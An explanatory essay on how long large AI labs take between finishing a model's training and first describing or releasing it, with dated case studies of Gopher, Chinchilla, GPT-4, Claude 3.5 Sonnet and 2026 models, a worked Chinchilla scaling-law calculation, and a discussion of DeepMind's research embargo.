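# Publication delay in large AI labs: how long finished models go undescribed, why, and what outsiders can infer

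## The steps between the end of training and the first public description

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, to December 2020. The public first heard of Gopher on 8 December 2021, when *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced it on the company's website.

After an AI company finishes training a model, its staff normally tune it, test it, put it to work inside the company, write it up and ask for permission to publish, often before anyone outside knows the model exists. People who judge the state of AI from company announcements are therefore relying on information that is somewhat out of date, and more so the longer these steps take.

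Publication delay is the time from the end of training (the date the model's main training run finished) to the first description, the first public document or statement in which the developer acknowledges the model and what it can do. Release delay runs from the same date to public release, the first day anyone can use the model, free or for a fee. Giving access only to chosen partners is a restricted release and does not end the release delay. Gopher's publication delay was about a year. Its release delay has no end, because DeepMind wrote in the model card (a developer's summary of a model's dates, uses, tests and risks), "We will not make this model available publicly."

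### The steps and how long they take

Training has two stages. Pretraining is the long first run, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous stock of it; Gopher worked through 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training is the tuning that follows, and it turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. (A system card is the longer, more recent form of the model card.)

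Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI spent six months tuning GPT-4, released in March 2023, for safety and ease of use. GPT-5.5 seems to have needed much less time. OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and press reports in late March had implied that pretraining of the model, which staff called "Spud", had only just ended. If so, all the later steps took about a month.

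Tests of the model's abilities and potential dangers begin before tuning is finished. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an independent evaluation group's comparison of the rules AI companies set themselves, lists evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. Outside testers often start early too. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints, saved copies of a model from partway through its development.

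Testing time has shrunk a great deal. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times story of April 2025, puts it at six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, an OpenAI model from that spring. People involved in the o3 tests complained that the work was less thorough and that they lacked resources. GPT-4's six months of testing must have overlapped with its six months of tuning, since OpenAI put the end of the model's training in August 2022, only seven months before the release.

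Meanwhile the company's staff start using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and deployment to customers. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems, and published the system card on 7 April. Six weeks passed between the first internal use and the first full description. Some of the tuning evidently happened in that time, because the February version was not the final one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later announced a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait need not delay an announcement, since testing and writing can continue during it.

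Writing up a model can take a long time. The Gopher paper reports results on 152 tasks, includes studies of toxicity and bias, and runs to more than a hundred pages. DeepMind released two companion papers the same day, one on the social risks of language models and one on a more efficient design. If DeepMind planned to release all three together, it had to wait until the last one was finished.

Companies rarely say when they started and finished writing a document, but such dates are available for Anthropic's risk reports, which are periodic documents on the dangers of its models. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for its pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finalized the text 67 days later, on 26 October, after reviews by an internal team and by METR. The August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July and came out 30 days later, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic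 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One or two months is probably towards the high end for writing and reviewing a product announcement, which can be much shorter than a risk report.

A finished text may then need the company's approval, which at DeepMind can be the longest step. DeepMind embargoes "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that publication is worthwhile, according to a Financial Times story quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The embargo applies to papers, so a model could be on sale for months before the paper on the method behind it appears.

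### Journal review: the case of AlphaGo

Some results also go through peer review, and the best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. After winning all but one of 500 games against other Go programs, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the reigning three-time European champion, at DeepMind's London office in October 2015. It won by five games to nil, becoming the first program to beat a professional player. Google announced the result in *AlphaGo* only in January 2016, on the day the paper appeared in the journal Nature.

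DeepMind took some care to keep the match quiet. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Manning, who was the treasurer of the British Go Association, recalls a phone call asking whether he was free in the week of 5 to 9 October. DeepMind would not tell him why until he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Between three and four months passed from AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui to the announcement. The full publication delay was longer by an unknown amount, because AlphaGo had finished training for the match before it began. Normal journal practice is enough to explain the delay, without concerns about competitors or safety. Journals take months to review a paper, and they commonly ask authors to keep their results out of the press until it appears.

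Developers of large language models now seldom wait for journal review before describing them. Machine learning conferences also spend months on review, but they generally let authors post a paper online first, so the review need not delay the first description. For Gopher, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, the developer published its own report on a date it chose. Journal review is therefore unlikely to explain a long silence about a language model in 2026.

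### How much delay is ordinary

The steps overlap, so the total time for each model is a better guide than the sum of the steps' lengths. GPT-4 took seven months from the end of training to release, and tuning and testing were enough to fill nearly all of that time. GPT-5.5 may have taken one month. Claude Mythos Preview took six weeks from first internal use, plus any time between the end of training and that first use.

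On these figures, a publication delay of one to three months for a 2026 model doesn't imply a special motive, and neither did a delay of six months in 2022 and 2023. Six months would be unusual today. GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). At that pace, a finished model held back for six months would fall several versions behind, so a company that waited that long would probably be doing so deliberately.

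DeepMind's embargo makes delays to research papers harder to interpret. A six-month wait under such a rule reflects the reason for the rule, so an outsider who sees a paper appear six months late learns little more than that someone classed it as strategic.

Gopher went undescribed for a year, longer than any single step for which there is a figure. Slow testing, writing three papers and a round of approvals could take twelve months if done one after another, so the length of the gap alone does not prove that DeepMind held the model back on purpose. That possibility is still worth considering for a gap of a year, though it would not be for one of eight weeks.

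These figures are biased because they all come from models that developers eventually announced. The typical delay would be longer if anyone could also count the models that companies never mention.

### Described, released, both or neither

A developer can describe a model without releasing it, and the reverse also happens. GPT-5.5 is the simple case because, on the same day, OpenAI opened it to paying subscribers and told reporters what it could do.

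In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that it had a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Shortly afterward, Acharya and Delaney wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the public would not get the model for months. The announcement had ended the model's publication delay but not its release delay. Gopher is another example, as is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described at length but gave only to selected partners.

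Google reversed this order with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making the model available in March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out the gap on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks after the first public version, according to Fortune (2025). Google's release-day claim that the model beat its competitors on industry benchmarks was technically a first description, but the information that would let an outsider check how Google had built and tested the model came late.

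Even a full-length report can leave out a lot. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's capabilities and limitations but omits its size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. The report still counts as the end of GPT-4's publication delay, although outsiders had to keep waiting to learn how OpenAI made the model.

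Then there are models that the developer has neither described nor released. Outsiders can only give past examples, because a model leaves the group as soon as its developer mentions it. AlphaGo belonged to this group in the autumn of 2015, and Gopher did for most of 2021. More recently, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2" in its August 2026 risk report and has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily when the company disclosed it.

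The gap between description and release can also grow for reasons other than secrecy. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month, but missed that date and another in mid-July (Fortune, 2026). Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Such events lengthen the release delay, but they don't affect the publication delay if the company has already described the model.

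### When is a model finished?

Both delays start at the end of training, but that date is not well defined. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points during training and keeps different versions at once, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Its staff were using one version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 while the company was still preparing the version it would describe in April. The end of training could mean the end of pretraining, the first version good enough for staff to use, or the final snapshot, and each choice gives a different delay.

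The measured delay can depend heavily on which step counts as the end of training. Counted from the end of pretraining in August 2022, GPT-4's publication delay is seven months. But OpenAI kept tuning the model for most of that time, so the version released in March 2023 was much newer, and counting from the last round of tuning might show hardly any delay. A statement that a model has "finished training" can therefore be misleading if it refers only to pretraining.

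The one-month figure for GPT-5.5 is uncertain for the same reason. The run that ended in March 2026 may have been reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model improves by trial and reward. If so, pretraining had ended earlier and the true delay was longer. Frequent updates make the delay even harder to measure. Goldman describes OpenAI's models as evolving through continuous, incremental changes, and when several releases share one pretraining run, the newest can rest on much older work than readers would expect from its version number. The most workable convention is to count from the end of the main training run and give the date of any later tuning separately, where the developer has disclosed it.

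Some models are never intended for release, so it makes little sense to speak of a release delay for them. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", including Model 2. The same risk report covers a "Model 1", which resembles the Mythos models and which Anthropic does not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An outsider who learns that a company has a dozen undescribed models cannot conclude that it is holding back a dozen products, since most of them may be experiments that served their purpose and were not developed further.

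## How to work out when a model was trained: Gopher, Chinchilla and later cases

Developers seldom announce when a main training run ended, so outsiders usually have to infer the date from details the developer published for other reasons, such as the month of a web crawl or an estimate of carbon emissions. Most of these details give only an earliest or a latest possible date. If the two are close together, outsiders can estimate the publication delay by subtracting the training date from the date of the model's first public description, which is normally given.

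### Where to look

The model card is the quickest place to start, because cards often have a line for the model's date. If that date is months earlier than the card, the developer probably had the model for some time before describing it. But one developer might enter the month training ended and another the month of publication, and the card may not explain which is meant. Some recent documents are even less helpful. Anthropic's transparency page for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives a release date of September 2026, but its passage on training mentions pretraining and post-training without dating either.

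The next clue is the date of the newest training data, which gives the earliest date a model could have finished training. The true date may be much later, because companies can train on old data and use the same data for several models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. An outsider could not tell from that date alone which of the three finished training first, or how long after January any of them finished.

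Post-training data cause the opposite problem, because they can make a model's main training run look more recent than it was. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company acquired some of the data as late as July 2026 and put the model on the EU market on 23 July. The latest data more likely went into tuning than into the main run, since a run that started in July would have left about three weeks to train, tune and test the model. The training material includes user conversations, as well as prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, all of which a company can add long after pretraining has ended. More of these summaries will follow, since the EU has required them for new models since 2 August 2025 and older models have until August 2027, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public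 Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

The next step is to check whether the paper describes any of its benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) as newer than the model. Developers have a reason to mention this, because a model may do well on a test just from having seen the questions during training, and they can't filter out questions from a test that doesn't exist yet. Such a remark gives a latest possible date for the end of training, which is hard to get any other way. Without an explicit remark, a new benchmark in a table of results doesn't show the model's age, since anyone can run a new test on an old model.

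Comparisons with rival models help to date the writing of a paper, but not the training of its own model. If a paper compares its model with one that a competitor announced in October, the authors were still working on the paper in October, but their model may have been a year old by then. Authors can also add a comparison in the last week before publication. These comparisons therefore support a long delay only if other evidence shows that the paper's own model came first.

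Passages on hardware and energy, often in an appendix, can be the most useful of all. Estimating a run's carbon emissions requires knowing where the chips were and when they were running, so these passages may give the months. But many give only the number of hours. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) quotes 1,200 hours on 6,144 chips and 336 hours on 3,072 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If one stretch followed the other, the run lasted 64 days. Because the figures don't include a month, the run could have ended at any time before Google published its paper on PaLM.

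Staff sometimes mention later, in an essay or an interview, when a model was trained. If the developer no longer publishes training details, such a remark may be the only evidence. People tend to use round numbers and count back from the day they are writing. They also don't always say which version of a model they mean, or whether "training" includes fine-tuning.

A date that gives only the month can be off by up to 30 days, and so can any delay calculated from it. That hardly affects a delay of a year, but it can make a one-month delay look like two months.

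### Gopher

Nearly every kind of evidence is available for Gopher. The model card dates the model to December 2020. Rae and colleagues collected the web pages and computer code in November 2020 and used a copy of Wikipedia from October, so training cannot have ended before November.

The Gopher paper also gives a latest date for the model's training. In explaining how DeepMind removed test questions from the training data, it warns that some test sets, "such as the Pile", appeared only after Gopher was trained. The Pile is a large public collection of text that its creators described in a 2020 paper. If the warning is accurate, DeepMind finished training Gopher before the end of that year.

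An appendix on computing power narrows the date further. Rae and colleagues write there that they "trained *Gopher* for 920 hours in November and December 2020" at a Google data centre in Georgia. Since 920 hours is just over 38 days, even an uninterrupted run that began on 1 November would have ended on 9 December, so training finished between 9 and 31 December 2020. DeepMind announced the model on 8 December 2021, 342 to 364 days later. The delay is more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because the team was still collecting web pages in November and probably didn't start training on the first of the month.

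The 920 hours also agree with the other figures. DeepMind used 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips and about 6.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which works out at 4.7 × 10¹³ operations per chip per second. That is 38% of the chip's maximum of about 12.3 × 10¹³, a believable speed for a run of this size, so the 920 hours probably cover the whole run.

Other details in the paper could still mislead a hurried reader about when Gopher was trained. The same appendix uses an October 2020 figure for the carbon intensity of the data centre's electricity, from a month before the run started. The main text compares Gopher with two 2021 models, Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. A reader who assumed Gopher was about as old as those models would date it most of a year too late.

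Those comparisons do show how late the writing continued. Rae and colleagues cite a forecast from September 2021, and their reference list includes a web page they consulted on 7 October 2021, two months before the announcement. In one of their test conversations, the user asks who won the women's US Open in 2021. Gopher answered Naomi Osaka, who won in 2020, but the 2021 winner was Emma Raducanu. One would expect this mistake from a model with no data after November 2020, but it is weak evidence because Gopher also got things wrong that were in its data. In the same conversation, for example, it answered that South America has no French-speaking countries.

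### What DeepMind did in the intervening year

The paper describes a lot of work besides the training run. Rae and colleagues:

- tested Gopher and its smaller siblings on 57 exam subjects, 62 tasks from BIG-bench (a collection of tests to which many researchers contributed) and 33 other tasks;
- had the models continue about 10,000 prompts, 25 times each, to measure how often they produced toxic text, and ran separate tests for bias about gender, race, religion, country and occupation;
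- turned Gopher into a conversational assistant in two ways, by giving it written instructions and by tuning it on dialogue;
- tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, summaries of financial news and Python code, to find out how best to adapt a large model to a new use;
- discovered that the compact number format they had used in training had caused many small updates to get lost, and tested remedies on a model with 417 million parameters;
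- tried to make models cheaper to train and run, by having a small model imitate a large one or by removing some of a model's connections, mostly with disappointing results.

DeepMind staff were also using the same data and models for other projects. One group used a ten-language version of the web data to build a model that looks up relevant passages as it writes. Another used Gopher to write questions that would make its conversational version behave badly.

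Computer time cannot account for the year. By Rae and colleagues' own figures, all the tests of Gopher together took less than 1% of the computing power of the training run, or about seven hours on the same chips at the same speed. Testing uses chips less efficiently, and DeepMind would have set aside fewer of them for it, but even at a hundredth of the speed the tests would have been over in a month. (The figures leave out the tuning and the efficiency experiments.)

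The time the researchers needed is a better explanation, but not all of this work had to wait for Gopher. Many of the efficiency experiments used much smaller models, and the team could have run them before or during Gopher's training. DeepMind could also have acknowledged the model before finishing the analysis, by publishing a short announcement with a few results in early 2021 and the full paper later. The amount of work therefore explains the late paper better than it explains why DeepMind said nothing about the model for a year.

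### Chinchilla

DeepMind described its next large language model, Chinchilla, in March 2022. The company had built it to test a prediction about how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. No public document gives the date Chinchilla finished training, so nothing supports the common assumption that it went undescribed for about as long as Gopher had.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) includes a model card that dates Chinchilla to March 2022, the month the paper was published. If training had ended that month, the team would have had to test the model on about 150 tasks and write up the results in under a month. That is unlikely, so the date probably refers to the paper. "Model date" therefore seems to mean publication in Chinchilla's card but the end of training in Gopher's, even though both cards follow the same template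 and come from the same company, with several authors in common.

The age of the training data doesn't narrow the date much. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same collection of text as Gopher, with the sources in slightly different proportions, so the earliest possible training date is again November 2020, 16 months before the paper.

Differences between the two models narrow down when Chinchilla was trained a little. Hoffmann and colleagues kept a more precise copy of the model's parameters during training to prevent the lost updates that had affected Gopher. They also dropped a text-preparation step that had turned exponents into ordinary digits, another flaw Rae and colleagues had reported. DeepMind must therefore have trained Chinchilla after studying what went wrong with Gopher, in 2021 at the earliest. Before choosing Chinchilla's size, the team also trained more than 400 smaller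 models, some with over 16 billion parameters, which would have taken time.

Hoffmann and colleagues name the chips, TPUv3 and TPUv4, but their account of the training doesn't say how long it took or when it happened. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) has a table with columns for training time and the date of the newest data, and both are blank for Chinchilla. The length of the run can be estimated because DeepMind used the same amount of computing for Chinchilla as for Gopher. On as many TPUv3 chips as Gopher used, the run would have taken five to six weeks, and on the same number of TPUv4 chips it would have taken less. Like the hours reported for PaLM, this estimate doesn't show in which month the model was trained.

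The best evidence for the latest date by which Chinchilla was finished comes from another DeepMind model. *Flamingo* (April 2022) describes a system for images and text whose largest version contains Chinchilla. Its developers left Chinchilla's parameters unchanged and trained new parts around them, so Chinchilla had to be complete before that work began. Training and testing a system with 80 billion parameters in the month between the two papers would have been very fast, so DeepMind probably had Chinchilla some time before it published the Chinchilla paper, though this evidence doesn't show how long.

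For Chinchilla's publication delay to match Gopher's, DeepMind would have had to analyze Gopher's flaws, train most of the 400 smaller models and finish Chinchilla by about April 2021, only four months after finishing Gopher. That is not impossible, but a delay of a few months fits the evidence better. Chinchilla's delay is best recorded as unknown.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The main evidence for when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained is a passing remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". The essay was new when Simon Willison linked to it on 29 January 2025, which suggests that the training took place between late January and late April 2024.

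By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had released two versions under the same name, one in June 2024, about seven months earlier, and one in October, about three months earlier. The delay was two to five months if he meant the June version and six to nine months if he meant the October version. Anthropic described and released each version at the same time, so the publication delay and the release delay are equal.

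Another passage in the essay suggests that Amodei meant the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He writes that the model came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. He could have meant a different version a few paragraphs later, but there is no sign of it, so the shorter range is the better one to use.

The cut-off of the training data narrows that range. Anthropic's developer documentation gives April 2024 as the cut-off for the June version. Willison (2025) calls this odd in a blog post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, because one would expect the newest data to date from before training started. If the cut-off is correct, training ended in April at the earliest, at the very end of Amodei's range. The delay until 20 June, the date in the version's technical name, would then be about seven to eleven weeks.

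The overlap may arise because Amodei meant that training lasted from January to April, not that it ended during those months, and Anthropic added newer data towards the end. Or he may have been talking only about pretraining, which might have ended as early as January, with the April data used for tuning. The delay from the end of pretraining could then be as long as five months. Two to three months seems the best estimate, because it doesn't require the documentation and the remark to refer to different stages of training.

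The longer range for the October version could easily mislead, because that version may well be a retuned model from the same main run, though Anthropic's documentation does not confirm this. If so, six to nine months passed between the end of that run and October, but the public was already using another model from it for the last four of those months, so Anthropic would not have been holding back a finished model all that time.

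Amodei also dated the training of a competitor's model, DeepSeek-V3, to November and December 2024. DeepSeek released it around the end of December, about a month before his essay, so the delay would be a few weeks, or two months at most. However, Amodei had no inside knowledge of DeepSeek, and he acknowledged that outsiders can't determine everything about its models. He was also not a neutral source, because he was using the dates to argue that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind.

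### GPT-4, and the cases side by side

Dating GPT-4 requires little inference. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives August 2022 as the month training finished, though the main part of the report doesn't mention it. OpenAI included the date to show how long it had spent on safety, so the safety sections of such documents are worth searching even when the technical sections reveal nothing. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, between six and a half and seven and a half months after training finished, depending on the day in August.

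The table below also includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models from 2026 with less certain dates. "Strong" means the developer dated the training run to within about a month. "Moderate" means a staff remark roughly agrees with other evidence, and "weak" means the date depends on an outsider's account or an assumption.

| Model | End of main training run | First description | Publication delay | Release delay | Evidence |
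|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 9–31 December 2020 | 8 December 2021 | 11–12 months | No public release | Strong: training hours and months from Rae and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | Unknown, 2021 or early 2022 | March 2022 | Unknown | No public release | No end date, only rough limits |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months | Strong: OpenAI's own statement |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | Probably April 2024, possibly as early as January | June 2024 | 2–3 months, possibly 5 | Same | Moderate: remark by Amodei and data cut-off |
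| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | January–April 2024, if from the same run | October 2024 | 6–9 months | Same | Weak: the shared run is an assumption |
| DeepSeek-V3 | November or December 2024 | December 2024 | Under 2 months | Same | Weak: a competitor's account |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown; staff had an early version on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 6 weeks from first internal use | Selected partners only at first | Strong for internal use, none for the end of training |
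| GPT-5.5 | Probably March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | About 1 month | Same | Weak: press reports |

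## How to judge whether competition caused a delay

DeepMind first described Gopher about a year after training it, and OpenAI first described GPT-4 about seven months after training it. People often explain such delays as attempts to avoid helping competitors. This is plausible, since AI research is expensive and anyone can read a paper for free, but it is hard to establish for any particular model. It makes sense to ask first what competitors would have gained from earlier publication, because a company has little reason to hide something its rivals can't use.

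### What rivals learn from a paper

Sometimes the most useful thing in a paper is the news that an idea works. A team deciding whether to spend months on an approach must consider that it might fail, and another company's success removes much of that doubt. A company can reveal that an approach works while keeping almost everything else secret. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts that OpenAI credited a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it had announced five days earlier, and about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on their own) running at once. Rivals learned that very large teams of agents were worth trying, but the announcement would not have enabled them to build the model.

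A recipe is worth more to rivals than knowing that a method works, because it also saves them experiments. It can include the model's size, the mixture of data, the training settings and the mistakes the developer made. Recipes also get out without a paper. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI announced Astra, The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", which means running information through the same block of the network several times. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, wondered whether OpenAI had leaked the story to get awkward news out of the way. A story like that gives competitors a technique to try, though they would still have to find the settings that make it work.

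Competitors also find out where the publisher stands, which can affect how much they spend and how soon they release their own models. In 2021, before DeepMind announced Gopher, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best model's score on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. Their average prediction for June 2022 was 57.1%. Hoffmann and colleagues list that prediction in the same table as Gopher's score of 60.0%. DeepMind had therefore already built a model that could beat the forecast, although it may not have run the test yet. A competitor who shared the forecasters' view of the field would have thought DeepMind was further behind than it was.

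### What Chinchilla's recipe was worth

Outsiders can rarely calculate how much a training recipe helps, but Chinchilla is an exception because its developers, Hoffmann and colleagues, published a formula. Until then, many developers had followed a 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each.

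Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Developers lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for every run, so models that saw less text looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their run length. That made extra text seem less important for large models than it is.

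The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not completely predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the last term shrinks as it trains on more text.

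For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. More than four fifths of the loss DeepMind could have avoided came from training on too little text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. This small drop removes nearly a fifth of Gopher's avoidable loss. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, above the 63.4% the forecasters had predicted for June 2023.

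A competitor without the recipe could have tried to match Chinchilla by training a Gopher-sized model for longer. That would have taken about 747 billion tokens and 2.5 times the computation used to train Gopher, according to the formula. The run would have lasted about 95 days on the 4,096 chips DeepMind used for Gopher, compared with 38 days for Gopher itself. The resulting model would also have been four times the size of Chinchilla and would have needed roughly four times as much computation for every word it produced.

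A competitor that kept to 300 billion tokens and built a bigger model would still have had a higher predicted loss than Chinchilla, at 1.941 against 1.937, even with unlimited parameters. A slightly different fit could erase that difference, but coming close to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, would still take a far larger and more expensive model.

Several laboratories had trained models in the older way before the Chinchilla paper appeared. The table lists the models' sizes from Hoffmann and colleagues, losses calculated from the formula, and computing power estimated by the usual rule of multiplying parameters by tokens.

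| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power (Gopher = 1) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.7 | 1.99 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 | 1.94 |
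| Gopher-sized model matching Chinchilla | 280 billion | 747 billion | 2.5 | 1.94 |

The losses for other companies' models are rough estimates, because the formula comes from DeepMind's own data. (Hoffmann and colleagues treat Gopher's and Chinchilla's computing power as equal, but the simple rule makes Chinchilla's about a sixth higher.) Still, Microsoft and Nvidia seem to have used 70% more computing power on Megatron-Turing than DeepMind used on Gopher, for practically the same result. Chinchilla beat the much larger Megatron-Turing on all but one of the common-sense tests that Hoffmann and colleagues compared.

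None of this shows that DeepMind's silence harmed Microsoft and Nvidia. They had already described their model when DeepMind described Gopher, and DeepMind may not have known the better rule while Microsoft and Nvidia were training their model.

Other researchers have since questioned the formula, some because of its wide margins of error and others because the three methods in the original paper gave different results, putting the ideal size for Gopher's computing budget anywhere from 40 to about 70 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper differed from the models' published designs by up to 15.2%. When they refitted the formula with different counts, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The result also held when they deliberately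 introduced fairly large errors, although errors that affected small and large models differently could change how the ratio varied with computing power.

The ratio is more reliable than the figure of 2.5, which depends on the exact coefficients and on extending a formula from models of up to about 16 billion parameters to one of 280 billion. The calculation therefore supports only a rough estimate of "about twice the computing power". That is still a large saving on a run that uses thousands of chips for weeks.

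However, a competitor could have discovered the main point with fairly little computing power. In one check, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of the size given by Kaplan's rule and a smaller one of the size given by their own, using the same computing power for each, and the smaller model performed better. Each run used less than a five-hundredth of the computing power used to train Gopher. The whole study took more than 400 models, but a rival who suspected that the old rule was wrong could have confirmed it with far fewer. DeepMind could not have counted on keeping the secret for long, and in March 2022 it published the formula in full.

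### DeepMind's embargo

By 2025 DeepMind had become more cautious and was embargoing strategic papers for six months. According to The Next Web, the scientists who described the rules to the Financial Times that April said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules particularly affected work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose product weaknesses.

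DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In Nolan's account of the response, DeepMind neither confirmed nor denied the six months.

This is unusually good evidence of a competitive motive, because people who had to follow the rules said what the rules were for. A copy of the policy or the scientists' names would make it stronger. It also concerns research papers in general, not any particular late paper.

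Protecting trade secrets doesn't explain all the research that DeepMind held back, either. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work in which Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Google might well want to keep an embarrassing comparison quiet even if competitors could learn hardly anything useful from it, and a paper about OpenAI's flaws would be more likely to hurt a competitor than help one. Concern for the company's reputation, or a wish to avoid a public quarrel, explains these cases better.

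It is unclear whether the embargo still exists in the same form. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day control of the company and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis) cover new roles, products and research but not the publication rules. Later that month, Nolan described the 2025 rules without mentioning a revision. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that staff in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say. That suggests the company had not become more relaxed about outside communication, though it is not evidence about the embargo itself.

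Other companies besides DeepMind also publish less than they used to. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes companies withholding research they might once have shared, and counts this as one of the things slowing the field.

### Publishing the results without the recipe

A company can protect a recipe without delaying publication by announcing the model on time and leaving the recipe out, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for reasons of competition and safety. OpenAI also said in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

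OpenAI's leaders weighed competition and safety differently. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, that safety would become a more important reason as models grew more capable. In another interview that week, quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever stressed the dangers of powerful AI and said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave safety as the main reason when OpenAI moved away from releasing its models openly.

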